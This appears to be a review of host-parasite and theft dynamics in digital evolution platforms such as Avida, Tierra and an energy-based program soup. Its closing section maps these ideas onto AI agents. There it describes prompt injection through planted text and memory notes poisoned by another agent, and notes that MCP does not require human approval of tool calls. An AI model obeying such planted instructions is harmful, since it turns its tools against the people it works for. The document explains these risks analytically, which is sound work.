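The Avida manual page *Environment file* describes some resources that all organisms deplete together and others whose quantity varies from cell to cell. An organism that depleted a local resource would mainly harm its neighbors, but they would still be its competitors rather than its hosts.

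### Taking resources from one another

Parasitism can arise when organisms hold resources that others can take, as in EVOLVE III, an early ecosystem model. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* describes organisms with genomes of up to 40 genes, which gathered resources from their surroundings and spent them on staying alive and reproducing. In 1992, O'Callaghan and Conrad let them gather resources from other organisms too, and the main relationship the researchers then saw was parasitic.

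Parasites in EVOLVE III needed only something worth taking and a rule that let them take it, so they could live off other organisms without running their code. Separating genomes is therefore not enough to keep parasites out if the platform allows them to exploit other organisms in another way. Avida's default rules also prevent this kind of parasitism, because an organism cannot take merit from its neighbours.

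The total population in EVOLVE III grew when organisms could live off one another. The review attributes this growth to the new niche, or way of surviving. Parasites can therefore harm their hosts while the world supports more organisms overall. The review does not report how much the hosts lost, so the result is better evidence that the rule made parasitism possible than of how harmful parasitism was.

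### Waste that anyone can use

An organism can also depend on another without taking anything from it, by using its waste, which biologists call cross-feeding. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* credits Luo and colleagues with introducing cross-feeding to Avida in 2019, but Ofria and Wilke had already described an environment that allows it. In that environment, nine computations earn rewards, and only the resources for the simplest ones flow in from outside. Each of the other resources is a by-product of a simpler computation.

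Using a by-product doesn't harm its producer if the producer has no use for it. But if one organism performs both a simple computation and the next one in the chain, while a second organism performs only the later computation, the second organism consumes a resource that the first produced and could have used itself. This comes close to exploitation, because the second organism benefits from work it doesn't do and leaves less for those that do it.

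Two features of Avida keep an organism that lives on by-products from depending closely on a particular producer. Every organism receives a basic amount of processor time from a default resource, so a consumer could still reproduce without by-products, though more slowly. And in Luo and colleagues' version, waste goes into a pool open to the whole world, so a consumer needs producers somewhere but not any particular neighbour. The review concludes that close, lasting partnerships cannot evolve through this kind of cross-feeding. For the same reason, an organism cannot become a specialist on one host by living next to it and using its waste.

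Other platforms keep waste near its producer. In *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability*, Pachepsky and colleagues (2002) studied organisms that could not digest some resources and released them into their immediate surroundings. According to the review, neighbours with complementary diets came to live off each other's waste, and more kinds of organism survived than in a control with random waste. The total population was smaller, probably because partners could not spread without each other.

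Even when waste stays local, a stable partnership can depend on how food is supplied. The review also describes Evo2Sim, a platform in which by-products spread gradually from cell to cell and become toxic as they accumulate. Rocabert and colleagues (2017) found that organisms that ate the by-products could coexist stably with the producers when fresh food arrived in batches and waste built up in between. When a steady flow washed the waste away, the producers no longer needed other organisms to remove it and eventually outcompeted those that lived on it.

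## Parasites added to Avida through an injection command

Avida's organisms have private memory and can't run each other's code, so a parasite needs another way to enter a host. In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) used Avida's existing inject command, which places a copy of a parasite inside another organism. Their main addition was a rule that makes infection depend on what the two organisms can compute, which lets hosts evolve resistance and parasites evolve to overcome it.

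### One infection, step by step

A host in these experiments had to perform at least one of nine logic tasks to reproduce. Performing any of the tasks gave it a unit of the same scarce resource, and its divide instruction failed without that unit.

Suppose that a host performs only the task NOT and carries a parasite that also performs NOT. The parasite spreads as follows:

1. Avida gives the host processor cycles, each enough to execute one instruction. Each cycle has an 80% chance of going to the parasite's code instead of the host's.
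2. The parasite uses its cycles to copy its own genome, one instruction at a time, into a separate block of memory inside the host.
3. When the copy is complete, the parasite executes the inject command, where a free-living organism would execute a divide instruction.
4. Avida picks a random location in the world. If it is empty, or if the organism there already has a parasite, the attempt fails.
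5. Otherwise, Avida compares the tasks that the parasite and the organism perform. The infection succeeds if they have at least one task in common.
6. The new parasite becomes a second thread in its host, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the host's own, and starts taking 80% of the cycles.

Zaman and colleagues modelled this on viruses that infect bacteria. A bacterium takes in food through receptors on its surface, and a virus can use the same receptors to get in. The bacterium can change its receptors, but it still needs to take in food through them.

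Unlike Tierra's first parasite, Avida's parasites have their own complete copying routine but take all their processor time from a host.

Virulence is the share of a host's cycles that its parasites take, and it was 0.80 in the main experiments. In later experiments with the same virulence, the first host needed 63 updates to reproduce and the first parasite needed 23. An infected host, left with a fifth of its cycles, would need about 315 updates. If the figure of 23 applies to a parasite inside an infected host, the parasite could try to infect about 13 other hosts in that time. The host might not live that long, because newborns land in random cells and replace whatever is there.

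Virulence also affects how the two populations change over time. When Zaman and colleagues set it to 1, infected hosts could no longer execute anything, and the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell like those of prey and predators. At 0.5, both populations settled at stable levels.

### What the designers fixed and what could evolve

In Avida, unlike Tierra, the experimenters supplied both the first parasite and its route into the host.

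| | Tierra | Avida in the 2011 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| First parasite | Arose from a mutation in the ancestor's descendants | An 80-instruction program that the experimenters placed in 400 cells |
| Route to the host | A template search and an ordinary call | The inject command |
| Suitable hosts | Programs within reach that have the right label | Uninfected organisms that share a task with the parasite |
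| Direct cost to the host | None, apart from competition | 80% of its processor cycles |
| Main way to resist | Not known in detail | Stop performing the parasite's tasks |

Evolution could still change which tasks the hosts and parasites performed. These tasks determined which hosts were resistant and how many kinds of host a parasite could infect. Genome length and copying speed could also evolve.

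*Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) states that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living organisms. A run therefore has parasites only if the experimenter adds them. These experiments provide evidence about what parasites do once they exist, but not about how easily they arise.

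The designers also ruled out some defences. An organism could have at most two threads, so a host that created a second one for itself would have had no room for a parasite. Zaman and colleagues prevented this by leaving out the instructions that create or control threads.

Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, describes another defence that hosts could have evolved. The inject command specifies which memory space inside the host the parasite should occupy, and it fails if the host already uses that space. Parasites might also have overwritten a host's unfinished offspring by specifying the space that held it. Zaman usually gave parasites separate memory spaces, which prevents both.

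### How the matching rule directs evolution

Avida offers six infection rules, which can favor different traits in hosts. Under the rule that Zaman and colleagues used in 2011, a host becomes easier to infect with each additional task it performs. Another rule lets a parasite infect a host only if the parasite performs all of the host's tasks and at least one more. A host that gains a task the parasite lacks is therefore protected from it.

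The first hosts and parasites in 2011 performed only NOT. A host could not reproduce without performing a task, so to escape it had to gain a new one and lose NOT. The original parasite could still infect a host that performed both NOT and NAND. Parasites could evolve to perform NAND in response, and keeping NOT benefited them because it still let them infect older kinds of host.

Hosts should specialise because a parasite is less likely to match a host that performs fewer tasks. If a parasite performs five of the nine tasks and a host's tasks are selected at random, the parasite would fail to match 44% of hosts with one task, 17% with two and 5% with three.

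In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) observed this pattern in experiments with the same rule. Most hosts performed a single task, while parasites often performed four or five.

### Diversity with and without parasites

Both platforms provide evidence that parasites can help more kinds of host survive, which is a possible benefit that a parasite-free design gives up.

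The evidence from Tierra is Ray's single pair of runs, described earlier, in which 15 size classes of host survived with the parasite and 8 survived without it.

Zaman and colleagues compared 50 runs with parasites and 50 without, each lasting 200,000 updates. In other versions, they turned off mutation halfway through. Because they could restart a run from the same state, they could compare the same community with and without further mutation.

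They sorted hosts by which of the nine tasks they performed and measured diversity with the Shannon index,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of hosts that perform combination *i*. If all hosts perform the same tasks, *H* is 0. If *n* combinations are equally common, it is ln *n*. An increase of 1 in *H* is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of equally common combinations by *e*, about 2.7.

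| Comparison | Increase in *H* | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| With parasites instead of without, mutation throughout | 1.784 | 1.506 to 2.063 | 6.0 |
| With parasites instead of without, mutation off after 100,000 updates | 1.15 | 0.933 to 1.434 | 3.2 |
| Extra gain from continued mutation when parasites were present | 0.652 | 0.321 to 0.973 | 1.9 |

The second row is the closest to Ray's test, because he also turned mutation off. Parasites increased diversity in both cases, so Ray's result was probably not just luck. The third row shows that parasites and mutation reinforced each other, since new mutations added some diversity without parasites but more with them.

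These figures describe communities in which parasites survived. Zaman and colleagues excluded nine of the 50 communities with parasites because the parasites had died out in at least one version of the run. In seven of the nine, the parasites died out before the halfway point. Of the communities that still had parasites when mutation stopped, only one lost them afterwards.

Zaman and colleagues suggested two explanations for the increase, which could both be true. Parasites may evolve to infect the most common kind of host, which gives rarer kinds an advantage until they become common. Resistance may also have a drawback, so that resistant hosts do better when parasites are common and worse when parasites are rare. The experiments did not distinguish between the two explanations.

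### How much of the effect comes from the design

The size of the increase in diversity depends partly on choices the experimenters made. Infection depended on a match between the tasks of parasite and host, and the researchers also measured diversity by task, so hosts could escape only by changing the trait that counted as diversity. Avida also has an infection rule that ignores tasks. A comparison using that rule would show what effect parasites have when switching tasks offers no protection, but Zaman and colleagues reported no such comparison in 2011.

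Little besides the parasites favored diversity among the hosts, because every task drew on the same resource. A platform without parasites can still support several kinds of organism if each task has its own limited resource, as in the environments described in the previous section, but these experiments don't show whether it would produce as much diversity.

The nine tasks also limited diversity. According to *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*, Zaman later allowed many more tasks and a larger population, and diversity kept rising with no sign of an upper bound.

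Adding a particular parasite doesn't always increase the number of host genotypes. Strona and colleagues took parasites from early in an Avida run and released them into a later stage of the same community. They did this in 748 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair was a control that received no such parasite. The number of host genotypes hardly changed on average, but in the most extreme cases it fell by 32% or rose by 12%. When the invading parasite's descendants persisted for at least 50,000 updates, the community had fewer host genotypes than its control in 89.5% of cases, with an average loss of about 4%.

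This doesn't contradict the 2011 result, because the communities already had parasites of their own. Having some parasites may increase diversity even if one more successful parasite reduces it.

### Harder tasks and easier escapes

In the 2014 experiments, Zaman and colleagues asked whether parasites also made hosts more complex. They measured a task's complexity by the number of NAND operations it requires. The hardest task, EQU, requires five, and the shortest program that performs it needs nearly 20 instructions that work together. Hosts gained nothing extra for performing a harder task.

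After 500,000 updates, EQU had evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up performing simpler tasks than hosts that kept their parasites.

A hard task protects a host no better than an easy one, so a simple arms race doesn't explain this. Hosts could in principle have switched back and forth between two easy tasks. But parasites kept the ability to perform tasks that hosts had abandoned, which Zaman and colleagues called the parasites' "memory". This made it risky for hosts to return to an old task, and the tasks they hadn't yet used were increasingly the hard ones.

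To test the explanation, they ran a test without populations. They picked a single host mutant that could resist the current parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. A parasite in this test gained little or nothing by keeping its old tasks. The resulting hosts were no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites.

The 2014 paper cites an earlier Avida experiment in which EQU evolved without parasites in 23 of 50 populations. In that experiment, organisms received extra processor time for performing the eight easier tasks, with larger rewards for harder ones. Parasites had the advantage of pushing hosts towards difficult tasks without a reward for each step.

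The researchers tested every possible single mutation in the most common host genotype from each run. To their surprise, mutations that replaced one task with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Such a host can gain a new task and lose the old one in a single step, so its descendants are more likely to escape the parasites. The difference was smaller but still present when the researchers compared hosts that performed identical tasks.

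### When partners evolve towards harm or help

In these experiments, the researchers set the parasites' virulence, and the parasites could not help their hosts. Vostinar and Ofria (2019), in *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation*, studied what happens when hosts and symbionts, the organisms living inside them, can both evolve to be more or less helpful. They used Symbulation, a simpler system than Avida, in which each host can carry a symbiont. A symbiont can steal resources from its host or donate some, and a host can defend itself or donate to its symbiont.

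The researchers varied the chance of vertical transmission, in which a symbiont's offspring passes into the offspring of its host, and whether offspring landed next to their parents or anywhere in the world.

Vertical transmission should favour helpful symbionts, because a symbiont then gains when its host reproduces. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* reports that higher rates of vertical transmission produced more cooperation, with or without spatial structure, as long as the starting population was varied enough. Cooperation did not evolve at any transmission rate when all the partners started out hostile, and parasitism did not evolve when they all started out cooperative.

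The effect of spatial structure depended on the rate of vertical transmission. Keeping offspring near their parents made partners more cooperative, or at least less hostile, when the rate was high or low. At intermediate rates it made them less cooperative, and in some treatments they evolved to harm each other.

Vostinar and Ofria attribute this to a loss of variety among the symbionts. Groups of closely related hosts can get rid of parasites, which leaves fewer kinds of symbiont nearby. The symbionts that can still infect new hosts are then less helpful on average. So a local world can protect hosts from parasites but also make cooperation less likely.

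In the 2011 Avida experiments, the rate of vertical transmission was zero. When a host divided, Avida removed its parasite, and the offspring also started uninfected. A parasite therefore gained nothing from its host's reproduction.

Avida has a setting that lets each parasite's virulence mutate. Under the 2011 rules, selection would probably favour high virulence. A parasite that took more cycles from its host would copy itself faster and delay the host division that would remove it. In a well-mixed world, the resulting shortage of hosts would affect milder parasites too. If vertical transmission were possible, a parasite could benefit from leaving its host enough cycles to reproduce.

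### Experimental control and the chance of surprise

Measuring how parasites affect an evolving population requires a control group, a similar population that evolves without them. In Avida, the experimenter can create one by not adding parasites. In Tierra under its standard settings, parasites would usually appear in the control group too. Ray avoided this by turning mutation off, but that also stopped the hosts from evolving. He could instead have forbidden programs to run each other's code, but this would also have prevented them from cooperating.

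An experiment that adds parasites through an injection command can test only the kind of parasitism that its designers thought of. Nobody planned Tierra's hyper-parasites, which captured parasites' processors, or the cheaters that later exploited cooperating programs. In the 2011 Avida experiments, a host could not take over its parasite's thread, so nothing like a hyper-parasite could evolve.

Avida could still produce surprises, as the easily switched tasks show, but these were in how hosts responded to a known threat, whereas Tierra produced new threats.

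Parasites that evolve by themselves can still be studied in careful experiments. Ray could have repeated his diversity test many times, since he chose the starting programs and had turned mutation off. His evidence is weak mostly because he did too few runs, not because of how the parasite originated.

Experimenters can also build exploiters into Tierra. The dissertation *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* describes a hand-designed predator that needed processor time from its prey to survive and reproduce. Predators and prey cycled much as Ray's hosts and parasites did.

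Avida's designers could also allow more surprises while keeping each host's memory private from other hosts. They could let virulence evolve, restore the instructions that control threads, and let parasites use the same memory spaces as their hosts. Parasites might then evolve to destroy a host's unfinished offspring, and hosts might evolve to block the spaces that parasites need. Experimenters would still decide when to inject the first parasite and could still run a control group without parasites.

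## Making theft costly instead of impossible

Experimenters using Avida can keep parasites out of a run by not injecting any. Jha and colleagues instead gave every program in a shared-tape soup an instruction for stealing energy, STEAL, and made each theft destroy part of the stolen energy. Programs that stole persisted, but usually as a minority.

### How the energy soup works

The soup contains 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, for a modified Z80 processor. A program can hold at most 255 units of energy and starts with that amount. A round goes as follows:

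1. The computer changes some bytes at random, at a rate of 1 in 128.
2. Every program receives 24 units of energy.
3. The computer pairs the programs and joins each pair into a ring of 64 bytes. Partners come from the whole soup in well-mixed runs, and from the four adjacent cells in runs on a grid.
4. Each program gets its own virtual CPU, which starts at that program's first byte.
5. The two CPUs run in random order. A program with energy *E*₁ executes the next instruction with probability *E*₁/(*E*₁ + *E*₂), where *E*₂ is its partner's energy. Every instruction costs one unit, even an invalid one.
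6. After at most 512 steps, the computer splits the ring, and each half keeps the energy it has left.

In the soups described earlier, a single CPU started with whichever program came first. Here both programs can run, but the one with more energy runs faster. If one program has 200 units of energy and its partner has 100, the first executes about two-thirds of the instructions. Tierra's slicer does not take into account how much processor time a program has used or saved.

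A program that executes STEAL takes an amount *δ* from its partner and keeps a fraction *α* of it, normally 80%. In some runs, programs could set *δ* by changing a register.

### What one theft is worth

Suppose a program receives 24 units, spends 11 on replicating, and can steal 8 units at 80% efficiency. Its energy then changes by the following amounts in one meeting:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
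|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 8 = 5 |
| Program steals | 24 − 11 + 6.4 = 19.4 | 24 − 11 + 6.4 − 8 = 11.4 |

Stealing brings an extra 6.4 units whatever the partner does, but if both steal, each ends up with 11.4 units instead of 13. Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The amounts in the table are rough, and they leave out the one unit that running STEAL uses. Jha and colleagues chose 11 steps for replication because a person can write a working replicator in 11 bytes. But in a meeting that they logged step by step, a program needed 40 steps to overwrite its whole partner. An income of 24 would not cover 40 steps every round, so a program would have to use its savings or copy only the essential part of itself.

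### Why theft pays once and still stays limited

A successful replicator overwrites its partner, and the new copy inherits the partner's remaining energy. The table instead treats the partner as a separate program that keeps its energy after the meeting.

Two programs that don't steal gain 26 units between them, while a stealer and its victim gain 24.4. If the stealer then overwrites its victim, its own offspring lose the 1.6-unit difference. Stealing therefore helps a replicator's lineage only if it changes which program overwrites the other.

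It can do this by making the stealer faster. Suppose both programs have the same energy and one steals 8 units. Its chance of executing the next instruction, which was 50%, becomes:

| Energy of each program before the theft | Stealer's chance of running next |
|---|---|
| 24 | 65% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 255 | 51% |

Theft is worth most to poor programs. A program that already holds 255 units can't keep most of what it takes.

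Programs that don't steal can save energy. By the figures above, one with 24 units would need 18 successful meetings to reach the maximum. If it then met a stealer with 24 units, it would initially have a 91% chance of running each instruction, and could finish an 11-step replication while the stealer ran about one step.

Heavy theft can also leave a pair without enough energy to finish copying. In the simplified analysis by Jha and colleagues, a stealer that takes *δ* units at every copying step runs out before it has finished if

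2*ε* < *L*(1 + (1 − *α*)*δ*),

where *ε* is the income per program and *L* the number of copying steps. The left side is the pair's joint income, and the right side is what the stealer uses and destroys. With an income of 24, 11 steps and 80% efficiency, the pair starves if *δ* is more than about 17.

This limit assumes that the programs have no reserves. A pair with full reserves has 510 units and would not starve at any theft size tested. Starvation therefore mainly restrains stealers that have low reserves and steal often.

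### A stealer stopped by an overwrite

The logged meeting shows how a program that doesn't steal can defeat one that does. The program that doesn't steal started with 200 units and the stealer with 157, and each theft took 16 units.

1. The stealer ran STEAL, which raised its energy to 168 and lowered its partner's to 184.
2. The partner's first instruction wrote two bytes over the start of the stealer's code, where that STEAL had been.
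3. The stealer ran another STEAL further along, which put it ahead by 179 units to 165. It then jumped back to its start to steal again.
4. The altered code there sent the stealer's CPU into the partner's half of the ring, where it reached a halt instruction and stopped.
5. The partner copied itself over the stealer, at a cost of one unit per byte.

The new copy had 177 units, all left over from the stealer, and the original had 127. The original's copying loop then continued past the end of the stealer and began writing the original's own bytes over themselves, still using one unit per byte.

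Jha and colleagues attribute the victory to the non-stealer's greater speed, but it initially had only a 56% chance of running the next instruction, and the stealer had more energy by the time the copying began. Luck in the order of the steps probably mattered too. None of the instructions the winner ran checked what its partner was doing, so it did not detect the theft and would have attacked a harmless partner in the same way.

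### Does selection keep stealing down?

In the main well-mixed runs, which lasted six million rounds, STEAL remained rare at every theft size and when programs chose the size themselves. Its rarity alone is weak evidence that selection worked against it, because STEAL consists of two particular bytes, which mutation seldom creates and easily breaks.

Jha and colleagues therefore ran an invasion test without mutation. They started with random programs, made 1% of them working replicators, and separately put STEAL into 1% of the programs. Stealers spread at first but stayed below 20% of the population, both on a grid and in well-mixed soups. Raising the theft size from 16 to 32 sharply reduced stealing, which fits the starvation limit of about 17.

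A larger experiment fits the limit much less well. The researchers made STEAL a single byte, so that it could evolve more easily, and tried four efficiencies with six theft sizes, running each combination ten times. If starvation were the main restraint, stealers should have been much rarer at low efficiencies, where each theft destroys more energy:

| Efficiency | Theft size above which a pair should starve | Average share of stealers |
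|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 75% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 67 | 20% |

The share of stealers was almost the same at 25% and 95% efficiency, even though five of the six theft sizes exceeded the calculated limit at 25% and none did at 95%. This may be because the formula assumes a theft at every copying step, while a real program can steal once and stop.

The theft size made more difference, but not in a regular way:

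| Theft size | Average share of stealers |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

The standard errors are about three to five percentage points, so the low value at 24 is probably not just noise. The starvation argument does not explain why stealing should recover at larger sizes. The amount a stealer gained per theft was weakly correlated with the share of stealers (*r* = 0.14) and accounts for only about 2% of the variation between runs.

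It is also unclear how many stealers there would be if theft had no effect. A random 32-byte program has a 12% chance of containing any given byte value. This is a crude benchmark, because evolved programs are not random and a program counts as a stealer only if it executes STEAL while replicating. Still, the overall average of about 20% shows only that stealers were in the minority. It does not show that selection made them rarer than they would have been by chance.

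### A rule that made stealing spread

To test whether selection acts on these instructions, Jha and colleagues added a SHARE instruction that gives energy to the partner without loss, and cut off energy income for any program with more than 128 units. They then compared soups in which the richer program always ran first with soups in which the first program was chosen at random.

Programs stole or shared much more when the richer program ran first. With a theft size of 16, stealing spread through much of the population, and average energy rose.

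A likely explanation is that theft could now bring new energy into the soup. A program above the threshold of 128 receives no income, but it qualifies again if its partner steals enough to push it below. Selection in this substrate can therefore favour stealing as well as oppose it, depending on whether theft reduces the total supply of energy. That depends on the income rule as well as on STEAL.

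The result also depended on which program was charged for each instruction. In the soup where stealing spread, the researchers charged the program whose CPU ran the instruction. When they instead charged the program whose memory the CPU was using, sharing became common.

Charging the owner of the memory gave programs another way to exploit a partner. In runs without STEAL, some programs sent their CPUs into the partner's half of the ring and did their copying from there, so the partner was charged for it. Jha and colleagues call this strategy mutualistic because the programs came to depend on each other. It lasted almost exclusively on grids. But it still lets a program reproduce at its partner's expense without any instruction for theft, much as Tierra's hyper-parasites took processor time with ordinary jumps.

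### Neighbours and unequal incomes

With equal incomes, stealing stayed limited both on a grid and in well-mixed soups. The grid mainly affected what kind of replicator evolved. Programs on the grid were more similar to one another and contained more structure, measured by how much better the soup compressed than the frequencies of single bytes would explain. On a grid, a replicator often meets its own relatives, so a complicated copying routine is more likely to survive intact.

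Space mattered more when the energy a program received depended on its location. On the grid, efficient replicators first appeared in energy-rich areas and later spread into poorer ones. Well-mixed populations stayed simple and had much less energy.

Jha and colleagues call this a collapse of the well-mixed populations, but they did not report that stealers took over. Every meeting ends with two programs, so the populations did not die out either. The result shows that replicators that meet partners from anywhere cope badly with unequal incomes, but it doesn't show that inequality encourages theft.

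The researchers also made programs earn their energy by doing sums. Each program had a number of its own, *x*, and a constant, *b*, and could read its partner's number, *y*. It could compute *x* + *b* alone or *x* + *y* as a joint task. The rewards formed another Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Partner does the joint task | Partner does the solo task |
|---|---|---|
| Program does the joint task | 144 | 48 |
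| Program does the solo task | 168 | 120 |

When free energy was available only to programs below a quarter of their capacity, the joint task became common and the solo task rare. Stealing rose and then fell. Programs on a grid solved the joint task more often than programs in well-mixed soups. But success at the joint task dropped sharply when programs had to find their own way of passing *y* to each other, so cooperation here depended partly on the platform making the partner's number easy to read.

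### Changing the order reverses the winner

Causes are hard to isolate in a population of evolving machine-code programs, so Jha and colleagues built a simpler model with 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. Random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

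In each meeting, one agent's strategy also replaces the other's. An agent's chance of winning this contest equals its share of the pair's energy. The three versions of the model differ only in when the contest and the copying happen.

A cooperator and a defector might each start with 10 units. If they play before the contest, the cooperator falls to 8 and the defector rises to 13.5, so the cooperator's chance of winning is 8/21.5, or 37%. If the contest comes first, the cooperator's chance is 50%.

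| Order of events | Cooperator's chance in this meeting | Strategy that took over |
|---|---|---|
| Play, hold the contest, copy the winner | 37% | Defection |
| Hold the contest, play, copy the winner | 50% | Cooperation |
| Hold the contest, copy the winner, play | 50% | Cooperation |

In the middle version, the defector still gains from exploiting the cooperator. But if the cooperator has already won the contest, its strategy takes over the defector's position, along with the 13.5 units there. The gain from exploitation goes to whichever strategy won, so it gives defectors no advantage. Pairs of cooperators also gain units while pairs of defectors lose them, which helps cooperators win later contests.

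Defection won in the top row even though defectors drained each other's energy. Wasteful exploitation is therefore not enough to make cooperation win.

The researchers then let the order evolve too. Each agent inherited one of the three orders along with its strategy, and when two agents met, their energies influenced whose order applied. Cooperation took over when two defectors lost energy or broke even. When two defectors gained 1 unit each, cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population.

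In *Evolutionary games on cycles*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) had found a similar reversal in the model that inspired this one. They placed cooperators and defectors in a ring, where each plays with its two neighbours. In one example, two cooperators playing each other earn 10 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector earns 11 and the cooperator earns 1.

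At the border between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors, the outermost cooperator earns 10 + 1 = 11 and the outermost defector earns 11 + 2 = 13. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their earnings and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent, the defector reproduces more and the defectors spread into the cooperators' group.

Now suppose that a random individual dies first and its two neighbours compete for the space. If the outermost defector dies, the outermost cooperator, with 11, competes against a defector from inside the defectors' group, with 2 + 2 = 4, and has a 73% chance of winning. If the outermost cooperator dies, a cooperator from inside the cooperators' group, with 20, competes against the outermost defector, with 13, and has a 61% chance. The border therefore tends to move in the cooperators' favour.

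This mechanism depends on cooperators having cooperative neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that defectors win in well-mixed populations. In their ring model, the order stopped mattering in the limit of weak selection when individuals played with the whole population. The model by Jha and colleagues doesn't need neighbours, because agents carry their energy from one meeting to the next.

The same mechanism may explain the Z80 soup, but this is less certain. There, programs steal and copy in the same meeting, and energy affects every step. A program can steal first to gain speed, or copy first and leave its partner's energy for its offspring. The researchers did not measure which order evolved programs use, so the model shows only a possible cause.

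### Other ways to charge for exploitation

Loss alone does not prevent exploitation in Avida either. *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History* describes Avida predators that get only 10% of the resources their prey has consumed and use 10 processor cycles on each successful attack. These predators cannot consume resources directly, so even an inefficient attack is better than none. The experimenters also made attacks fail when prey became scarce, which kept the predators from wiping out their prey.

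Nanopond, an earlier program soup, penalises failed attacks. According to Adam Ierymenko's source file *nanopond.c*, every instruction uses one unit of energy, and a program can run the KILL instruction to erase a neighbour. An attack on an established neighbour succeeds with a probability between 6% and 31%, depending on how a number in the attacker's register compares with a label in the neighbour's genome. If the attack fails, the attacker loses a third of its energy.

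A successful KILL removes the protection from the victim's cell but leaves the victim's energy there. The attacker can then put its offspring in that cell, and the offspring inherits the energy, as in the soup of Jha and colleagues.

Nanopond also has a SHARE instruction that divides two neighbours' energy equally and succeeds at least 75% of the time. A poor program can use it to take energy from a rich one. For example, a program with 100 units could share with a neighbour that has 900 and gain 400, without penalty. Ierymenko's code counts successful shares but does not record which side gained.

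Cicala and colleagues penalized computation instead of theft by giving programs fewer meetings the longer they took on their polynomials. Programs evolved code that distinguished the polynomial test from a meeting and took a shorter path during the test. The penalty reduced the work it measured but left copying in meetings unpenalized. A penalty for theft could fail in the same way if programs found a route that the platform did not count as stealing, as they did when they used their partners' resources for copying.

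### How far the result goes

Jha and colleagues found that most replicators do not steal energy under several sets of rules. They conclude that cooperation can evolve among programs that have no memory of earlier meetings and no choice of partner. This conclusion is broader than the evidence supports, because these replicators still erase their partners, and part of the reason they don't steal may be that their offspring will inherit the partner's energy anyway.

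The researchers excluded lossless theft because it would remove the dilemma. At 100% efficiency, two stealers would each end a meeting with 13 units, the same as two programs that don't steal. However, stealers made up only about 20% of the population at 95% efficiency, where a theft of 8 units destroys 0.4. Lossless theft might therefore make less difference than one would expect from the argument about waste, but nobody has tested it in this soup.

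In preliminary runs with incomes from 12 to 64, programs starved if the income was too low and had little need of one another's energy if it was too high. The researchers chose an income of 24 because they thought it gave the best balance. They did not report how the share of stealers changed with income.

The largest gap concerns memory access, which is unrestricted in this soup. Jha and colleagues leave the range between shared and private memory for later work. Restricting access might not reduce theft. In the logged meeting, the victim stopped the stealer by overwriting its code, so write protection would have blocked that defence but still allowed STEAL.

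Experimenters could test this by adapting Nanopond's rule so that each attempt to write to a partner's memory succeeds with a fixed probability, then lowering that probability from one set of runs to the next. Programs would need a separate way to place their offspring, as in Tierra and Avida, or the restriction would stop reproduction along with the defence.

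## AI agents that can read, call and write to one another

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools and work through a task over many steps. People now run agents in teams, and these agents increasingly interact with other people's agents. Jha and colleagues compare the open memory of their soup to agents that share prompts (their written instructions), though they note that many systems restrict such access. Whoever connects agents has to decide what each one can read, run and change, as Ray did for the programs in Tierra.

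### From memory permissions to agent interfaces

| On a digital evolution platform | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Reading another program's code | Seeing another agent's messages, files or memory |
| Running it | Calling another agent's tools, or obeying text that it wrote |
| Overwriting it | Changing a memory, file or message board that the other agent uses |
| Searching for a template | Choosing a tool or an agent by its description |
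| Using processor time | Spending a computing budget or making paid calls to a model |

Calling a tool is much like making a call in Tierra, but a Tierra parasite runs its host's code on its own virtual CPU, whereas a tool call or a task handed to another agent usually runs on the receiving agent's computers. The receiving agent's operator then bears the cost unless it charges the caller.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in one stream of text, called its context, and nothing firmly separates the two. If a document contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may carry it out. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Many models still fail to resist planted instructions, but some have resisted them in tests. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send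 them convincing sounding tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes), which now looks too strong.

A Tierra program that only reads its neighbour's code keeps control of its own CPU. But a language-model agent can lose control of its tools just by reading text from an unfamiliar agent, much as a parasite can lose control of its CPU by calling a hyper-parasite's code.

Write access can have the same effect later. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and the system adds the relevant ones to their context when a new task begins. *SMSR* (2026) points out that these notes shape what the agent does next, so they work as instructions. Being able to add notes makes the memory useful, but it also lets an attacker influence the agent. Changing a note that another agent will read is therefore similar to a Core War program writing instructions that a neighbour's CPU then runs.

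### What two standards expose by default

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. An application called the host manages a model's connections to servers, each of which offers tools such as file search or database queries. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation, gives each server only the context it needs and controls any interaction between servers.

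This keeps servers apart much as Avida keeps organisms apart. But the separation ends at the model, which reads the descriptions of all available tools to choose among them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can find and call tools by itself. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call.

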